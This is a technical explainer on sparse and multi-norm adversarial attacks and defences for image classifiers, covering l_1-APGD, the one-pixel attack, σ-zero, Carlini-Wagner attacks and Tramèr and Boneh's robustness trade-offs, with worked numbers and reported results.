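Suppose the weights are again 3, −2, 1 and 0.5, and the image has the values 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With a budget of 1, the attacker can raise the first coordinate by only 0.4 before it reaches the maximum value of 1. Lowering the second to 0 uses another 0.3, and raising the third uses the remaining 0.3. The score rises by 2.1 instead of the 3 that would be possible if pixel values had no limits, and three coordinates change instead of one.

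If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a coordinate can move by one half on average, so using up a budget of ε takes a little more than 2ε coordinates. At radius 12, that is about 25 of the 3,072 coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image. The best step is still very sparse, but the right number of coordinates to change depends on the picture and on the slopes, so a fixed 1% will not suit every image.

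The range also changes how an attack should return to the permitted set. To find the nearest point of a plain l_1 ball, an attack subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every proposed change and sets any change smaller than λ to zero, with λ chosen so that the total falls to ε. The elastic-net attack uses the same shrinking operation.

For example, suppose an attack would raise three coordinates by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05, and the radius is 0.4. Then λ is 0.2, and the changes become 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Clipping these changes to the valid range afterwards can leave part of the budget unused, as shown earlier. The exact method limits each change to the available room while computing λ. If the first coordinate can rise by only 0.1, λ is 0.025 and the changes are 0.1, 0.275 and 0.025, which add up to 0.4. Croce and Hein showed that this takes essentially no more computation than ignoring the range.

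The l_1-APGD attack uses the exact projection and varies how many coordinates it moves at each step. It starts with a fifth of all coordinates, to explore quickly, and then moves fewer as it refines the best image found so far. By the end it typically moves on the order of 2ε coordinates, although the method doesn't require this. A stronger version begins in a ball of radius 3ε, continues at 2ε and finishes at ε. Starting in a larger ball helps because the most damaging images tend to lie on the low-dimensional faces of the permitted set, which are hard to find directly but lie inside any larger ball.

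Croce and Hein included this attack in a suite with three kinds of attack and tested CIFAR-10 networks at l_1 radius 12. A network trained against l_infinity changes classified 88.7% of unaltered images correctly but only 4.9% under attack. For a network trained against l_2 changes, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 26.9%. So the weakness that Sharma and Chen found on digits also appears on photographs, at a customary l_1 radius and against attacks aimed directly at the network. Some published results had also been much too high. One network with a reported l_1 robust accuracy of 59.6% scored 7.6% in these tests.

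### When l_1 training fails

Training against l_1 changes proved unusually difficult. Croce and Hein cite an earlier attempt with PGD that produced a CIFAR-10 network with less than 8% robust accuracy at radius 12. In their own trials, networks often learned to resist the training attack without becoming robust to other l_1 attacks.

They suspect that ordinary l_1 PGD always changes roughly the same number of coordinates, so training covers only a small part of the permitted set. Since l_1-APGD varies this number, it should be harder to overfit to. A network trained with ten steps of l_1-APGD reached 60.3% robust accuracy, compared with 51.9% for the best earlier network, and 87.1% accuracy on unaltered images. The explanation remains a conjecture. A combination of five other attacks reduced the new network's robust accuracy to 59.7%, which suggests that it had overfitted a little to l_1-APGD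 as well.

### Capping each coordinate

l_1 attacks concentrate their changes. In an October 2026 preprint, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested whether these attacks depend on moving a few coordinates very far. They kept the l_1 budget and added a cap on the change to each coordinate. The budget was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. The caps ranged from 2/255 to 64/255, with an uncapped attack for comparison. Under a cap of 8/255, an attacker needs at least 128 coordinates to use a budget of 4.

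Shirian and colleagues ran three attacks, l_1-APGD, SLIDE and a minimum-norm attack called FMN, on six ordinarily trained networks. For each of the 18 combinations, they looked for the smallest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. These caps had a median of 8/255, and none exceeded 32/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, and the median reduction in the largest change was 80%.

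The 97% is partly due to the selection rule, which excludes any cap that keeps less than 95% of the attacks' success. The tightness of the caps is more informative. When the attacks had to keep 99% of their success, the median cap rose only to 32/255, about an eighth of the pixel range.

The attacks compensated for the cap by changing more coordinates. Shirian and colleagues measured this with the effective support, ||δ||_1²/||δ||_2². If k coordinates change equally and the rest don't change, the effective support is k, and very small additional changes barely affect it. The effective support nearly tripled at the selected caps.

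For example, l_1-APGD fooled ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, on 89% of the images the network had classified correctly. When no pixel value could change by more than 4/255, the attack still succeeded on 85%. That cap equals the customary l_infinity radius for ImageNet, so the capped changes also lie inside the l_infinity ball. Their sizes add up to at most 20, less than a hundredth of the total that the l_infinity ball alone allows.

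The capped changes might have been less concentrated because they were smaller in total. To check, Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped change and ran the uncapped attack on the same image with the same total as its budget. On ResNet-50, the median largest change was 0.457 and the effective support was 215 without the cap, compared with 0.016 and 1,770 with it. The uncapped attack succeeded on 97% of these images. A network can therefore have very different weaknesses at the same l_1 distance from an image, and which kind is found depends partly on the attack.

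Clipping a finished attack to the cap worked far worse than searching within the cap from the start. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, l_1-APGD succeeded on about 92% of images when it searched within the cap throughout, but on only 47% when Shirian and colleagues clipped its results afterwards. For FMN, the success rate fell from about 92% to 4%. Clipping removes part of the change without adding it back elsewhere in the image. FMN's success rate probably fell further because FMN searches for the smallest successful change, so removing any part of that change can make the attack fail.

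Some comparisons with the uncapped attacks are unreliable. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network, l_1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped change is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed many adversarial examples. With the cap of 4/255 selected for this network, the success rate was 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate found. In a similar case on ResNet-50, running the attack five times instead of once reduced the gap between capped and uncapped success from 4 percentage points to 2.

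Adversarially trained networks gave mixed results. On Croce and Hein's l_1-trained network, l_1-APGD kept 97% of its success under a cap of 32/255, although without a cap it fooled the network on only 8.7% of images. Both attacks tested needed a looser cap of 64/255 against a network trained on l_1, l_2 and l_infinity changes. Against two networks trained to resist l_infinity changes, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, l_1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. This makes sense because those networks had learned to withstand small changes to every coordinate, and an attacker with a small total budget must rely on large changes to a few.

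SLIDE fooled the ImageNet network on only 6% of images, compared with 21% for l_1-APGD, so it missed most of the successful changes that a cap of 4/255 might have ruled out. This may be why SLIDE kept its success under that cap, which seemed to conflict with the other results.

Shirian and colleagues also compared the changed photographs with the originals using LPIPS and DISTS, two distance measures based on the internal responses of neural networks. For l_1-APGD on ResNet-50, the cap of 4/255 reduced the median LPIPS distance by 68% and the median DISTS distance by 62%. Both measures are meant to approximate human judgement, but the researchers didn't test people and don't claim that the capped changes are harder to see.

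### Values of p between 1 and 2

Raising p slightly above 1 discourages large changes without adding a cap. For a linear score with weights w_i, the size of the best change to coordinate i is proportional to |w_i|^(1/(p−1)). Compared with the coordinate of largest weight, one with half that weight changes half as much at p = 2, a quarter as much at p = 1.5, a tenth as much at p = 1.3 and a thousandth as much at p = 1.1.

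In the February 2026 preprint *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They attacked nine network designs on four image collections, including flowers and German traffic signs, after both ordinary and adversarial training.

Comparing values of p requires equally strong attacks. For each network, collection and p, Eilers and colleagues therefore chose the radius that reduced accuracy to one third of its value on unaltered images. A network that normally classified 90% correctly would score 30% under every attack. This method avoids converting radii between norms, but it cannot be used to determine under which norm a network is more robust, because it compares the shapes of equally successful changes.

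They measured sparsity in two ways, both of which largely ignore tiny changes. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unequally the total change is shared among the coordinates. The Hoyer measure compares the l_1 and l_2 sizes:

(√n − ||δ||_1/||δ||_2) / (√n − 1)

The Hoyer measure is 0 when all coordinates change equally and 1 when only one changes. Changing 300 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 each gives a Hoyer value of 0.70 and a Gini index of 0.90.

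Three further measures describe the perturbation's smoothness, or how gradually it varies from one pixel to the next. Two measure how much blurring changes the perturbation, either by averaging nearby pixels or by removing fine detail. The third measures the error when the perturbation at each pixel is predicted from the values and slopes at its neighbours.

Smoothness rose with p until about 1.4, then levelled off. Sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. To choose a compromise, Eilers and colleagues rescaled each of the five measures to run from 0 to 1 and found the p that made the lowest one as high as possible. This was usually near 1.3 for convolutional networks and often between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers, a newer design that compares patches from across the image. They recommend a p between 1.3 and 1.5.

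This range depends on assuming that a good attack should be both sparse and smooth, and that the five measures matter equally. The rescaling also hides the size of the differences, since a measure that barely varies with p still runs from 0 to 1. Eilers and colleagues suggest that sparsity and smoothness make changes harder to notice, but they didn't test this on people either.

Part of the pattern also comes from the attack algorithm. The formula for a linear score predicts ever sparser changes as p approaches 1, yet both sparsity measures peaked near 1.3. Eilers and colleagues attribute this mainly to their switch from l_1-APGD at p = 1 to Auto-Frank-Wolfe at p = 1.01 and above. The switch can't fully explain the peak, because Auto-Frank-Wolfe also produced the values just below 1.3. The paper is also inconsistent about which method gives sparser changes near p = 1, though Auto-Frank-Wolfe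 changed fewer pixels for most networks.

After adversarial training, successful attacks with p near 1 had to alter a larger share of the image, and on some transformers almost all of it. This seems to conflict with the results of Shirian and colleagues, whose l_infinity-trained networks forced attackers to concentrate their changes. But Eilers and colleagues trained their networks differently, on changes with p drawn at random between 1 and 2, which included large changes to a few pixels.

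## The l_0 count: few pixels, changed by any amount

A limit on the l_0 count forces an attacker to change few coordinates, which an l_1 budget only encourages. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) set the limit at one pixel, which the attacker could change to any colour.

Their attack sees only the probability that the network gives each class, so it has no slopes to follow. It uses differential evolution, a search that keeps a pool of guesses and improves them by combining them. Each guess consists of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 random guesses and then repeats three operations, up to 100 times:

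- for each guess, build a rival by taking another guess and adding half the difference between two more;
- try the rival on the image and read off the probability of the wanted wrong class;
- keep whichever of the two gives the higher probability.

If the three guesses have red values of 200, 120 and 60, the rival's red value is 200 + 0.5 × (120 − 60), or 230. At first the guesses are far apart and the search makes large jumps. As they gather around good pixels, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. (The paper prints a plus sign where the usual formula has a minus, probably by mistake.)

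Su and colleagues attacked three networks on two versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. This table gives the share of images for which changing one pixel produced some wrong label.

| Network | Kaggle version | Original version |
|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 31.4% |

The original version gives the better measure. The Kaggle version, from a website that hosts machine-learning contests, includes blurred and rotated pictures, and its success rates include images that the networks had misclassified before the attack. The networks' error rates on the Kaggle version were 12% to 15%. For the original version, Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, as did a follow-up, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019).

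With three pixels, the success rate on the Kaggle images rose to 86.5% for the All Convolutional Network, and with five it was 86.3%. An attacker who may change five pixels can also make any three-pixel change, so the true rate on the same network can't be lower with five. Either the search missed some successes or the networks differed. The paper's text lists the All Convolutional Network for both tests, but a table caption lists Network in Network for the five-pixel test.

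### One pixel in a larger picture

One pixel is a noticeable part of a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 1,024 pixels. The ImageNet photographs that Su and colleagues used had 51,529 pixels (227 by 227), so about 50 pixels would cover the same share of the picture. Changing one pixel still fooled AlexNet on 16% of 150 photographs. AlexNet was an easy target, with an accuracy of only 57%, and it gave its wrong answers an average probability of only 23%. But the search had about 50 times as many positions to explore and no more attempts, so it may have missed some vulnerable pixels.

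The changes were large. On the Kaggle images, the successful attacks moved each colour channel of the pixel by 123 to 145 levels on average, about half the range. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) also penalises the size of the change during the search. Its attack changes five pixels and moves each channel by only 19 levels on average.

### Pixels or coordinates

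Halving or doubling a perturbation doesn't alter the number of pixels it changes, so the l_0 count isn't a norm. An attack that has left the l_2 ball can return by shrinking the whole perturbation. But if an attack has changed 30 pixels and the l_0 limit is 20, it must restore ten of them to their original values.

Twenty colour pixels contain 60 coordinates. If each coordinate changes by its full range of 1, the change has an l_1 size of 60 and an l_2 size of 7.7, far above the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 12 and 0.5.

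A limit of 60 coordinates is looser than a limit of 20 pixels, because it also lets the attacker change one colour channel in each of 60 pixels. A limit of 20 coordinates is stricter than both. The difference is large even for one pixel, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels but 4.8 billion possible sets of three coordinates.

Some papers count changed pixels, and others count changed coordinates. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) counts pixels, as Carlini and Wagner did. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) counts the 3,072 coordinates separately. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) gives the common CIFAR-10 radius as 360, which corresponds to 120 pixels with three coordinates each.

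### Why the search is hard

The number of possible sets of pixels grows very quickly with the limit.

| Pixels changed | Sets in a 32 × 32 image | Sets in a 227 × 227 image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 51,529 |
| 2 | 523,776 | 1.3 billion |
| 3 | 178 million | 23 trillion |
| 5 | 9.3 trillion | 3 × 10^21 |

For each set of pixels, the attacker must also choose the colours. With only the eight extreme colours, in which every channel is 0 or 1, five pixels can be coloured in 32,768 ways.

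To attack a linear classifier, it is enough to work out how much each coordinate can move the score within the valid range and change those with the largest effects. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so changing two pixels together may change the label even when changing either one alone does not. Cinà and colleagues note that finding the smallest number of pixels that must change is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

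The permitted set is also not convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points can leave the set. Every l_p ball with p of at least 1 is convex. If only one coordinate may change, the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) alters two coordinates. In an image with three greyscale pixels, the one-pixel changes lie on three lines and the two-pixel changes on three planes.

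For p between 0 and 1, the ball is a star whose sides curve inwards and whose points touch the corners of the l_1 diamond of the same radius. At p = 1/2 and radius 1, two coordinates that change equally can each change by at most 0.25, compared with 0.5 in the diamond. At p = 0.1 the limit is about 0.001, so the star has almost shrunk to a cross. These sizes double when the perturbation doubles, as a norm requires, but the size of a sum can exceed the sum of the sizes, which a norm doesn't allow. At p = 1/2, the changes (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) each have size 0.5, but their sum has size 2. The l_0 count satisfies the rule about sums, but it isn't a norm either, because it stays the same when the perturbation doubles.

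Finding the right pixels to change is hard, but returning a proposed image to the permitted set is easy despite the set's shape. Croce and Hein clip each pixel to the valid range, keep the changes that bring the image closest to the proposal, and restore all other pixels to their original values.

### Choosing pixels by their slopes

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) chose pixels by their estimated effect on the network's outputs. Their attack on MNIST digits computes two slopes for each pixel: how fast the target digit's output rises as the pixel brightens, and how fast the other nine outputs rise in total. A pixel is useful to the attack if the first slope is positive and the second is negative.

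Few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs. Suppose one pixel has slopes of 5 and 0.1 and another has slopes of −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies by itself, but their slopes add up to 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair does. The attack picks the qualifying pair whose two sums have the largest product, ignoring the sign, turns both pixels fully on, and recomputes the slopes. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels but 80 million triples, so searching larger groups would take far more computation.

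The attack succeeded in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts, each aimed at one specific wrong digit. The successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. In a smaller test, turning pixels off instead of on succeeded 64.7% of the time.

The attack never reverses a choice, so an early mistake permanently uses up part of the count. Croce and Hein later ran it against a different MNIST network, with any wrong digit treated as a success, and it changed a median of 46 pixels. Their own attack, CornerSearch, changed a median of seven. CornerSearch tries each pixel individually at its extreme values, ranks the results, and tests random combinations drawn mostly from the top of the list. It changed a median of two pixels on CIFAR-10 and a median of 50 out of 50,176 pixels on larger photographs from a simplified ImageNet task.

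### A smooth stand-in for the count

The count has no useful slope, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a coordinate moves and then stays there. Cinà and colleagues replace it with

δ_1²/(δ_1² + σ) + … + δ_n²/(δ_n² + σ)

where σ is 0.001. A coordinate that hasn't moved adds 0 to the sum. One that has moved by 0.01 adds 0.09, one that has moved by 0.1 adds 0.91, and one that has moved by 0.5 adds 0.996. The sum is therefore close to the count when every change is either zero or large, and an optimiser can follow its slope.

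Used alone, this formula leaves tiny changes on every coordinate, so after each step the attack sets any change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. The attack raises it while the network is fooled, to remove more changes, and lowers it otherwise.

Over 1,000 steps, σ-zero changed fewer coordinates than every other attack in tests on 18 networks. Against the l_1-trained CIFAR-10 network from *Mind the Box*, it changed a median of 32 of 3,072 coordinates, compared with 52 for FMN, the fastest of the other strong attacks. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the median was five of 150,528 coordinates. The next-best attack there changed seven and took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero.

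### Avoiding bright dots

A pixel changed to an extreme colour usually looks like a stray dot. Capping every change at the same value can help, but a cap loose enough to be useful still leaves visible specks in a clear sky. Croce and Hein instead gave each pixel its own cap, based on how much the image varies around it.

For each colour channel, the attacker computes the standard deviation of the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, then does the same vertically. The square root of the smaller value is s. The attacker may multiply the channel by any factor between 1 − κs and 1 + κs, where κ was 0.4 on CIFAR-10. If the two standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.25, s is 0.3, and a channel with the value 0.5 may range from 0.44 to 0.56. In a region of uniform colour, or along a perfectly straight horizontal or vertical edge, s is zero and the pixel can't change. The attacker uses a single setting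 for all three channels, within each channel's limits, so the pixel mostly becomes lighter or darker rather than changing colour.

With the caps, the attack needs to change more pixels. In one photograph, changing 0.04% of the pixels was enough without the caps, while the capped attack changed 2.7%. The capped attack also succeeded less often, on 50% to 70% of images for ordinarily trained networks. Croce and Hein base their claim that these changes are imperceivable on enlarged examples.

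### Attacks and training in 2025 and 2026

Scionis and colleagues point out that the available benchmarks do not cover sparse changes. Researchers often use Sparse-AutoAttack, which combines three attacks. Two are versions of Sparse-PGD, which uses gradients to choose its changes. The third, Sparse-RS, swaps pixels at random and keeps only the swaps that help the attack.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) combines the two ideas in an attack called GRS. The attack uses the slopes to propose which pixels to swap and which extreme colour to give each new one. It then runs the network on the result and keeps the swap only if the right label's lead shrinks. This check matters because slopes poorly predict the effect of a change as large as replacing a whole pixel. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.10 to 0.28. Accepting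 every swap without the check left 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images correctly classified.

In 17 of 18 main tests, GRS was stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack or within one point of it, while using less than half the maximum computation. The robust accuracies under GRS were as follows.

| Networks | Pixels allowed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 6.0% |
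| CIFAR-10, trained against l_infinity changes | 20 | 3.1% to 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l_2 changes | 20 | 6.4% to 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse changes | 20 | 34.8% and 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 20 / 50 / 100 | 17.2% / 3.3% / 0.9% |
| ImageNet, XCiT trained against l_infinity changes | 20 / 50 / 100 | 44.6% / 26.4% / 14.5% |

σ-zero did much worse in these tests, leaving 19% to 37% on the CIFAR-10 networks trained against l_infinity or l_2 changes. This need not contradict its earlier success. It looks for the fewest coordinates, which may be scattered over many pixels, while these tests limited pixels.

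Training against sparse changes clearly helps, but it takes a lot of computation. The two networks in the table trained on attacks of 20 steps each. When Zhong and colleagues cut this to a single step, robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0% with one training method and from 61.7% to 31.0% with the other.

Zhong and colleagues trace the collapse to the attack's choice of pixels. Under l_infinity, similar collapses happen because single-step changes are the wrong size. Here, scaling the changes down didn't produce successful attacks either, so the single step was changing the wrong pixels. Training is also unstable, because a small adjustment to the network can move the worst change to entirely different pixels. They smooth the loss by using less absolute labels and balancing accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. This prevents the collapse and narrows the gap between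 one-step and 20-step training.

Detecting sparse changes may be easier than resisting them. *USAD* (2026) tests a statistical detector on Sparse-PGD changes to 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels and reports near-perfect detection.

### Dead pixels and stickers

Croce and Hein compare a limit on the count to failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. Failed pixels are scattered and can be far from their true values, as in a sparse attack, but nobody chooses where they occur. When Su and colleagues tried many random one-pixel changes on each Kaggle image, at least one worked on 16% to 50% of images, depending on the network, so a single random failure would do harm less often. Shrinking a photograph also reduces the effect of a dead pixel. If software shrinks a 12-megapixel picture to 224 by 224 pixels by averaging, each new pixel combines about 239 old ones, and one dead pixel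 shifts it by about one brightness level at most.

The l_0 count is the same for a solid patch and for scattered dots, but stickers and dirt cover adjoining pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 961 positions for a 2 by 2 patch and 45.5 billion sets of four pixels, so a network could withstand every such patch and still fail on four scattered pixels. Real marks can also be much larger than the usual limits. A sticker that covers 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph changes about 500 pixels, five times the largest ImageNet limit in the table above. One can model such marks by limiting the attacker to groups of neighbouring pixels, but *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that few studies have done so.

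## One classifier measured under several norms

Most results so far come from different networks attacked under different norms, so a gap between two results may be due to the network or the norm. Carlini and Wagner removed this ambiguity by attacking the same networks under each measure. They measured changes by the number of pixels changed, the l_2 norm and the l_infinity norm, and for each one looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label.

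Their l_2 attack minimises

||δ||_2² + c × f(x + δ)

where f(x + δ) is zero or less exactly when the network gives the wanted label. They tried seven formulas for f. The best one takes the highest score of any other label, subtracts the score of the wanted label, and replaces negative results with zero. Once the network gives the wanted label, this f stops pushing and the optimiser can concentrate on shrinking the change. The attack searches for the smallest c that still succeeds.

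The other two measures are hard to optimise directly, so the attacks minimise them indirectly. To reduce the number of changed pixels, the attack runs the l_2 version, estimates how much each pixel contributed, fixes the least useful one at its original value, and repeats until the l_2 version fails. Under l_infinity, penalising only the largest change makes the search swing back and forth between coordinates. The attack instead penalises every change above a limit, and lowers the limit by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

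All three attacks succeeded on every one of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The mean sizes were as follows.

| Wanted label | Pixels changed | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest wrong label | 5.9 | 0.17 | 0.0092 |
| Random wrong label | 13 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| Hardest wrong label | 24 | 0.51 | 0.019 |

The network misclassifies 20% of the images before any change is made. About a fifth of the distances in the first row are therefore zero, and leaving them out would raise the mean l_2 distance from 0.17 to about 0.21.

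The columns aren't comparable and describe different altered images. Moving all 3,072 coordinates by 0.013 would give an l_2 size of 0.72, more than twice what the l_2 attack needed.

Comparing networks within a column is also risky if they classify different kinds of images. Making the MNIST network give a random wrong label took a change of 16 pixels, an l_2 change of 1.76 or an l_infinity change of 0.16. The network was about 1.2 times as hard to fool as the CIFAR-10 network by pixel count, 5 times as hard by l_2 and 12 times as hard by l_infinity. Carlini and Wagner warn against such comparisons for the l_0 count too, because image sizes differ. Their attack changed 410 pixels of an average ImageNet photograph, 26 times as many as on MNIST, but the changed pixels made up 0.46% of the photograph and 2% of the MNIST image.

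The table is safest for comparing attacks on the same network, where a smaller mean distance indicates a better search. The figures are still only upper bounds. For the easiest wrong label on CIFAR-10, for example, the older repeated sign method found a mean l_infinity distance of 0.0078, smaller than the table's 0.0092.

The size of a defence's benefit also depends on the norm. Carlini and Wagner compared an ordinary network with one protected by defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of on plain labels. Its inventors had reported that it reduced the success of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks still succeeded every time. When the attacks aimed for random wrong labels on CIFAR-10, distillation increased the mean number of pixels changed by only about 15%, from 13 to 15. It increased the mean l_2 distance by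 about 80%, to 0.60, and the mean l_infinity distance by nearly as much, to 0.023.

### Data on which no classifier resists both balls

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one network can resist several kinds of change at once. They began with artificial data on which it can't.

Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong coordinate, x_0, equals y with probability p_0 and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates are weak, each drawn from a bell curve with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is a constant divided by √d. One weak coordinate gives almost no information about the label, but the sum of all d gives a lot.

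Suppose p_0 is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. A classifier that reads only the strong coordinate is right 95% of the time. Changing every coordinate by 0.04 doesn't affect its accuracy, but an l_1 change of 2 can flip the strong coordinate between +1 and −1 and make the classifier wrong every time. A classifier that reads only the sum of the weak coordinates is right 97.7% of the time, because the sum has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100. An l_1 change of 2 moves the sum by at most 2 and barely affects this classifier's accuracy, but changing every weak coordinate by 0.04 can move the sum by 400 and reduce accuracy to 2.3%.

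Tramèr and Boneh prove that for an l_infinity radius of 2η and an l_1 radius of 2, every classifier's error rates under the two norms average at least 50%, however it combines the coordinates. A classifier that always gives the same answer achieves 50%.

Suppose one attack subtracts 2η from every weak coordinate of an example with label +1. The weak coordinates are then centred on −η, as in a −1 example, while the strong coordinate is still +1 with probability p_0. A second attack reverses only the strong coordinate of an example with label −1, which uses an l_1 budget of 2. The weak coordinates are still centred on −η, and the strong coordinate is now +1 with probability p_0. The two attacks produce the same distribution of inputs from examples with opposite labels, so any prediction that is right under one attack is wrong under the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged.

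The proof extends to other pairs of dual norms, such as l_1.5 and l_3. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that this data is far simpler than photographs, so the theorem doesn't show that the same trade-off must hold for real classifiers. They address that question with experiments.

### Training against three balls on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner advised defenders to concentrate on l_2, arguing that a defence that stops their l_2 attack would stop their other attacks too. This is plausible for a defence that makes the attack fail at every distance, especially as their l_0 attack is built on the l_2 attack. The conclusion doesn't follow for a network trained to resist l_2 changes only up to some radius.

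Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks against each of three balls separately, and against all three together, using two methods. The "average" method trains on one attacked image from each ball. The "worst" method trains only on the most damaging of the three. Tramèr and Boneh tested each network on 1,000 digits with several attacks per norm.

| Trained against | Unaltered | l_infinity, 0.3 | l_1, 10 | l_2, 2 | All three |
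|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| l_infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| l_1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| l_2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All, average | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All, worst | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The last column counts a digit only if the network withstands every attack in every ball. The l_2-trained network fails almost completely under l_infinity, which isn't surprising because moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an l_2 size of 8.4, more than four times the radius used in training.

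If making a network robust to one ball did not reduce its robustness to the others, a single network could match the best specialist in each column. It would then score at most 71.8% against all three, the lowest of the specialists' scores. The best network scored 19 points lower.

Part of the shortfall comes from misleading gradients. l_infinity training on MNIST produces thresholds that make the gradient zero at background pixels. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained against all three balls learned the same thresholds. These networks looked robust to l_1 and l_2 attacks that follow gradients, but attacks that use only the network's answers succeeded.

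The misleading slopes also corrupt adversarial training, which rewards a network for a low loss on the images that its attack finds. Thresholds keep the attack from finding the images where the loss is high. On slope-based l_1 and l_2 attacks, the l_infinity-trained network had a lower loss than the networks trained on those attacks, even though those networks were far more robust. Training with attacks that don't need slopes, or training for certificates, might avoid the problem, but Tramèr and Boneh expected both to take a lot of computation.

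The trade-off is clearer on CIFAR-10. Networks trained against a single ball scored 71.0% for l_infinity at radius 4/255 and 66.2% for l_1 at radius 7.84. The best network trained against both balls scored 61.1% against both, about 5 points below the ceiling set by the l_1 network. It also reached 100% accuracy on its training images, which suggests that it memorised many of them because it lacked features that resist both kinds of change.

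### Mixing two kinds of change

An attacker may also combine norms within a single image. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use a fraction β of one norm's radius and 1 − β of the other's. With β at one half on CIFAR-10, the attacker can move every coordinate by up to 2/255 and distribute a further total change of 3.9 among the coordinates where it does the most damage.

Mixing an l_infinity attack with an l_1 attack is no more effective against a linear classifier than using the stronger attack alone. If the full l_infinity attack lowers the score by 5 and the full l_1 attack lowers it by 3, an even mixture lowers it by 4. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against both balls, mixed attacks reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh regard this as close to what a linear classifier would do.

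Rotations and shifts behave differently because their effect on the pixels isn't a sum of small independent changes. Combining them with l_infinity changes reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. The networks had trained on both kinds of change, but only separately.

A classifier that resists two l_p balls doesn't always resist their mixtures either. Tramèr and Boneh show that for some settings of the artificial data, only a nonlinear classifier can resist both the l_1 and l_infinity balls, and no classifier can resist their mixtures.

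### The l_2 ball that comes with the other two

The mixed changes fill the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set containing both. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, by Croce and Hein, calculates the radius of the largest l_2 ball that fits inside this hull. For a linear classifier, a slightly simpler version of the result follows from the dual norms.

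Suppose the classifier gives an image a positive score s, and no change within l_1 radius ε_1 or l_infinity radius ε_∞ can make the score negative. The largest possible falls in the score are ε_1||w||_∞ and ε_∞||w||_1, so s is at least as large as each of them. The squares of the weights can't add up to more than the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights. Therefore

||w||_2² ≤ ||w||_∞ × ||w||_1 ≤ s²/(ε_1 × ε_∞)

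The l_2 distance from the image to the boundary is s/||w||_2, which must then be at least

√(ε_1 × ε_∞)

At the customary CIFAR-10 radii of 12 for l_1 and 8/255 for l_∞, the guaranteed l_2 radius is √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.614. Croce and Hein's exact formula also gives 0.614, although *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* prints a slightly higher value, 0.6178. The guarantee exceeds the customary l_2 radius of 0.5 without any l_2 training or testing.

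Without the hull, the two balls contain much smaller l_2 balls. The largest l_2 ball inside the l_infinity ball has radius 0.031, and the largest inside the l_1 ball has radius 0.217. The largest inside their union is barely bigger, with the radius of 0.22 mentioned earlier. The smallest change in l_2 norm that leaves both balls moves one coordinate by 8/255, the l_infinity limit, and spreads the rest of the l_1 budget over the other 3,071 coordinates, about 0.004 each.

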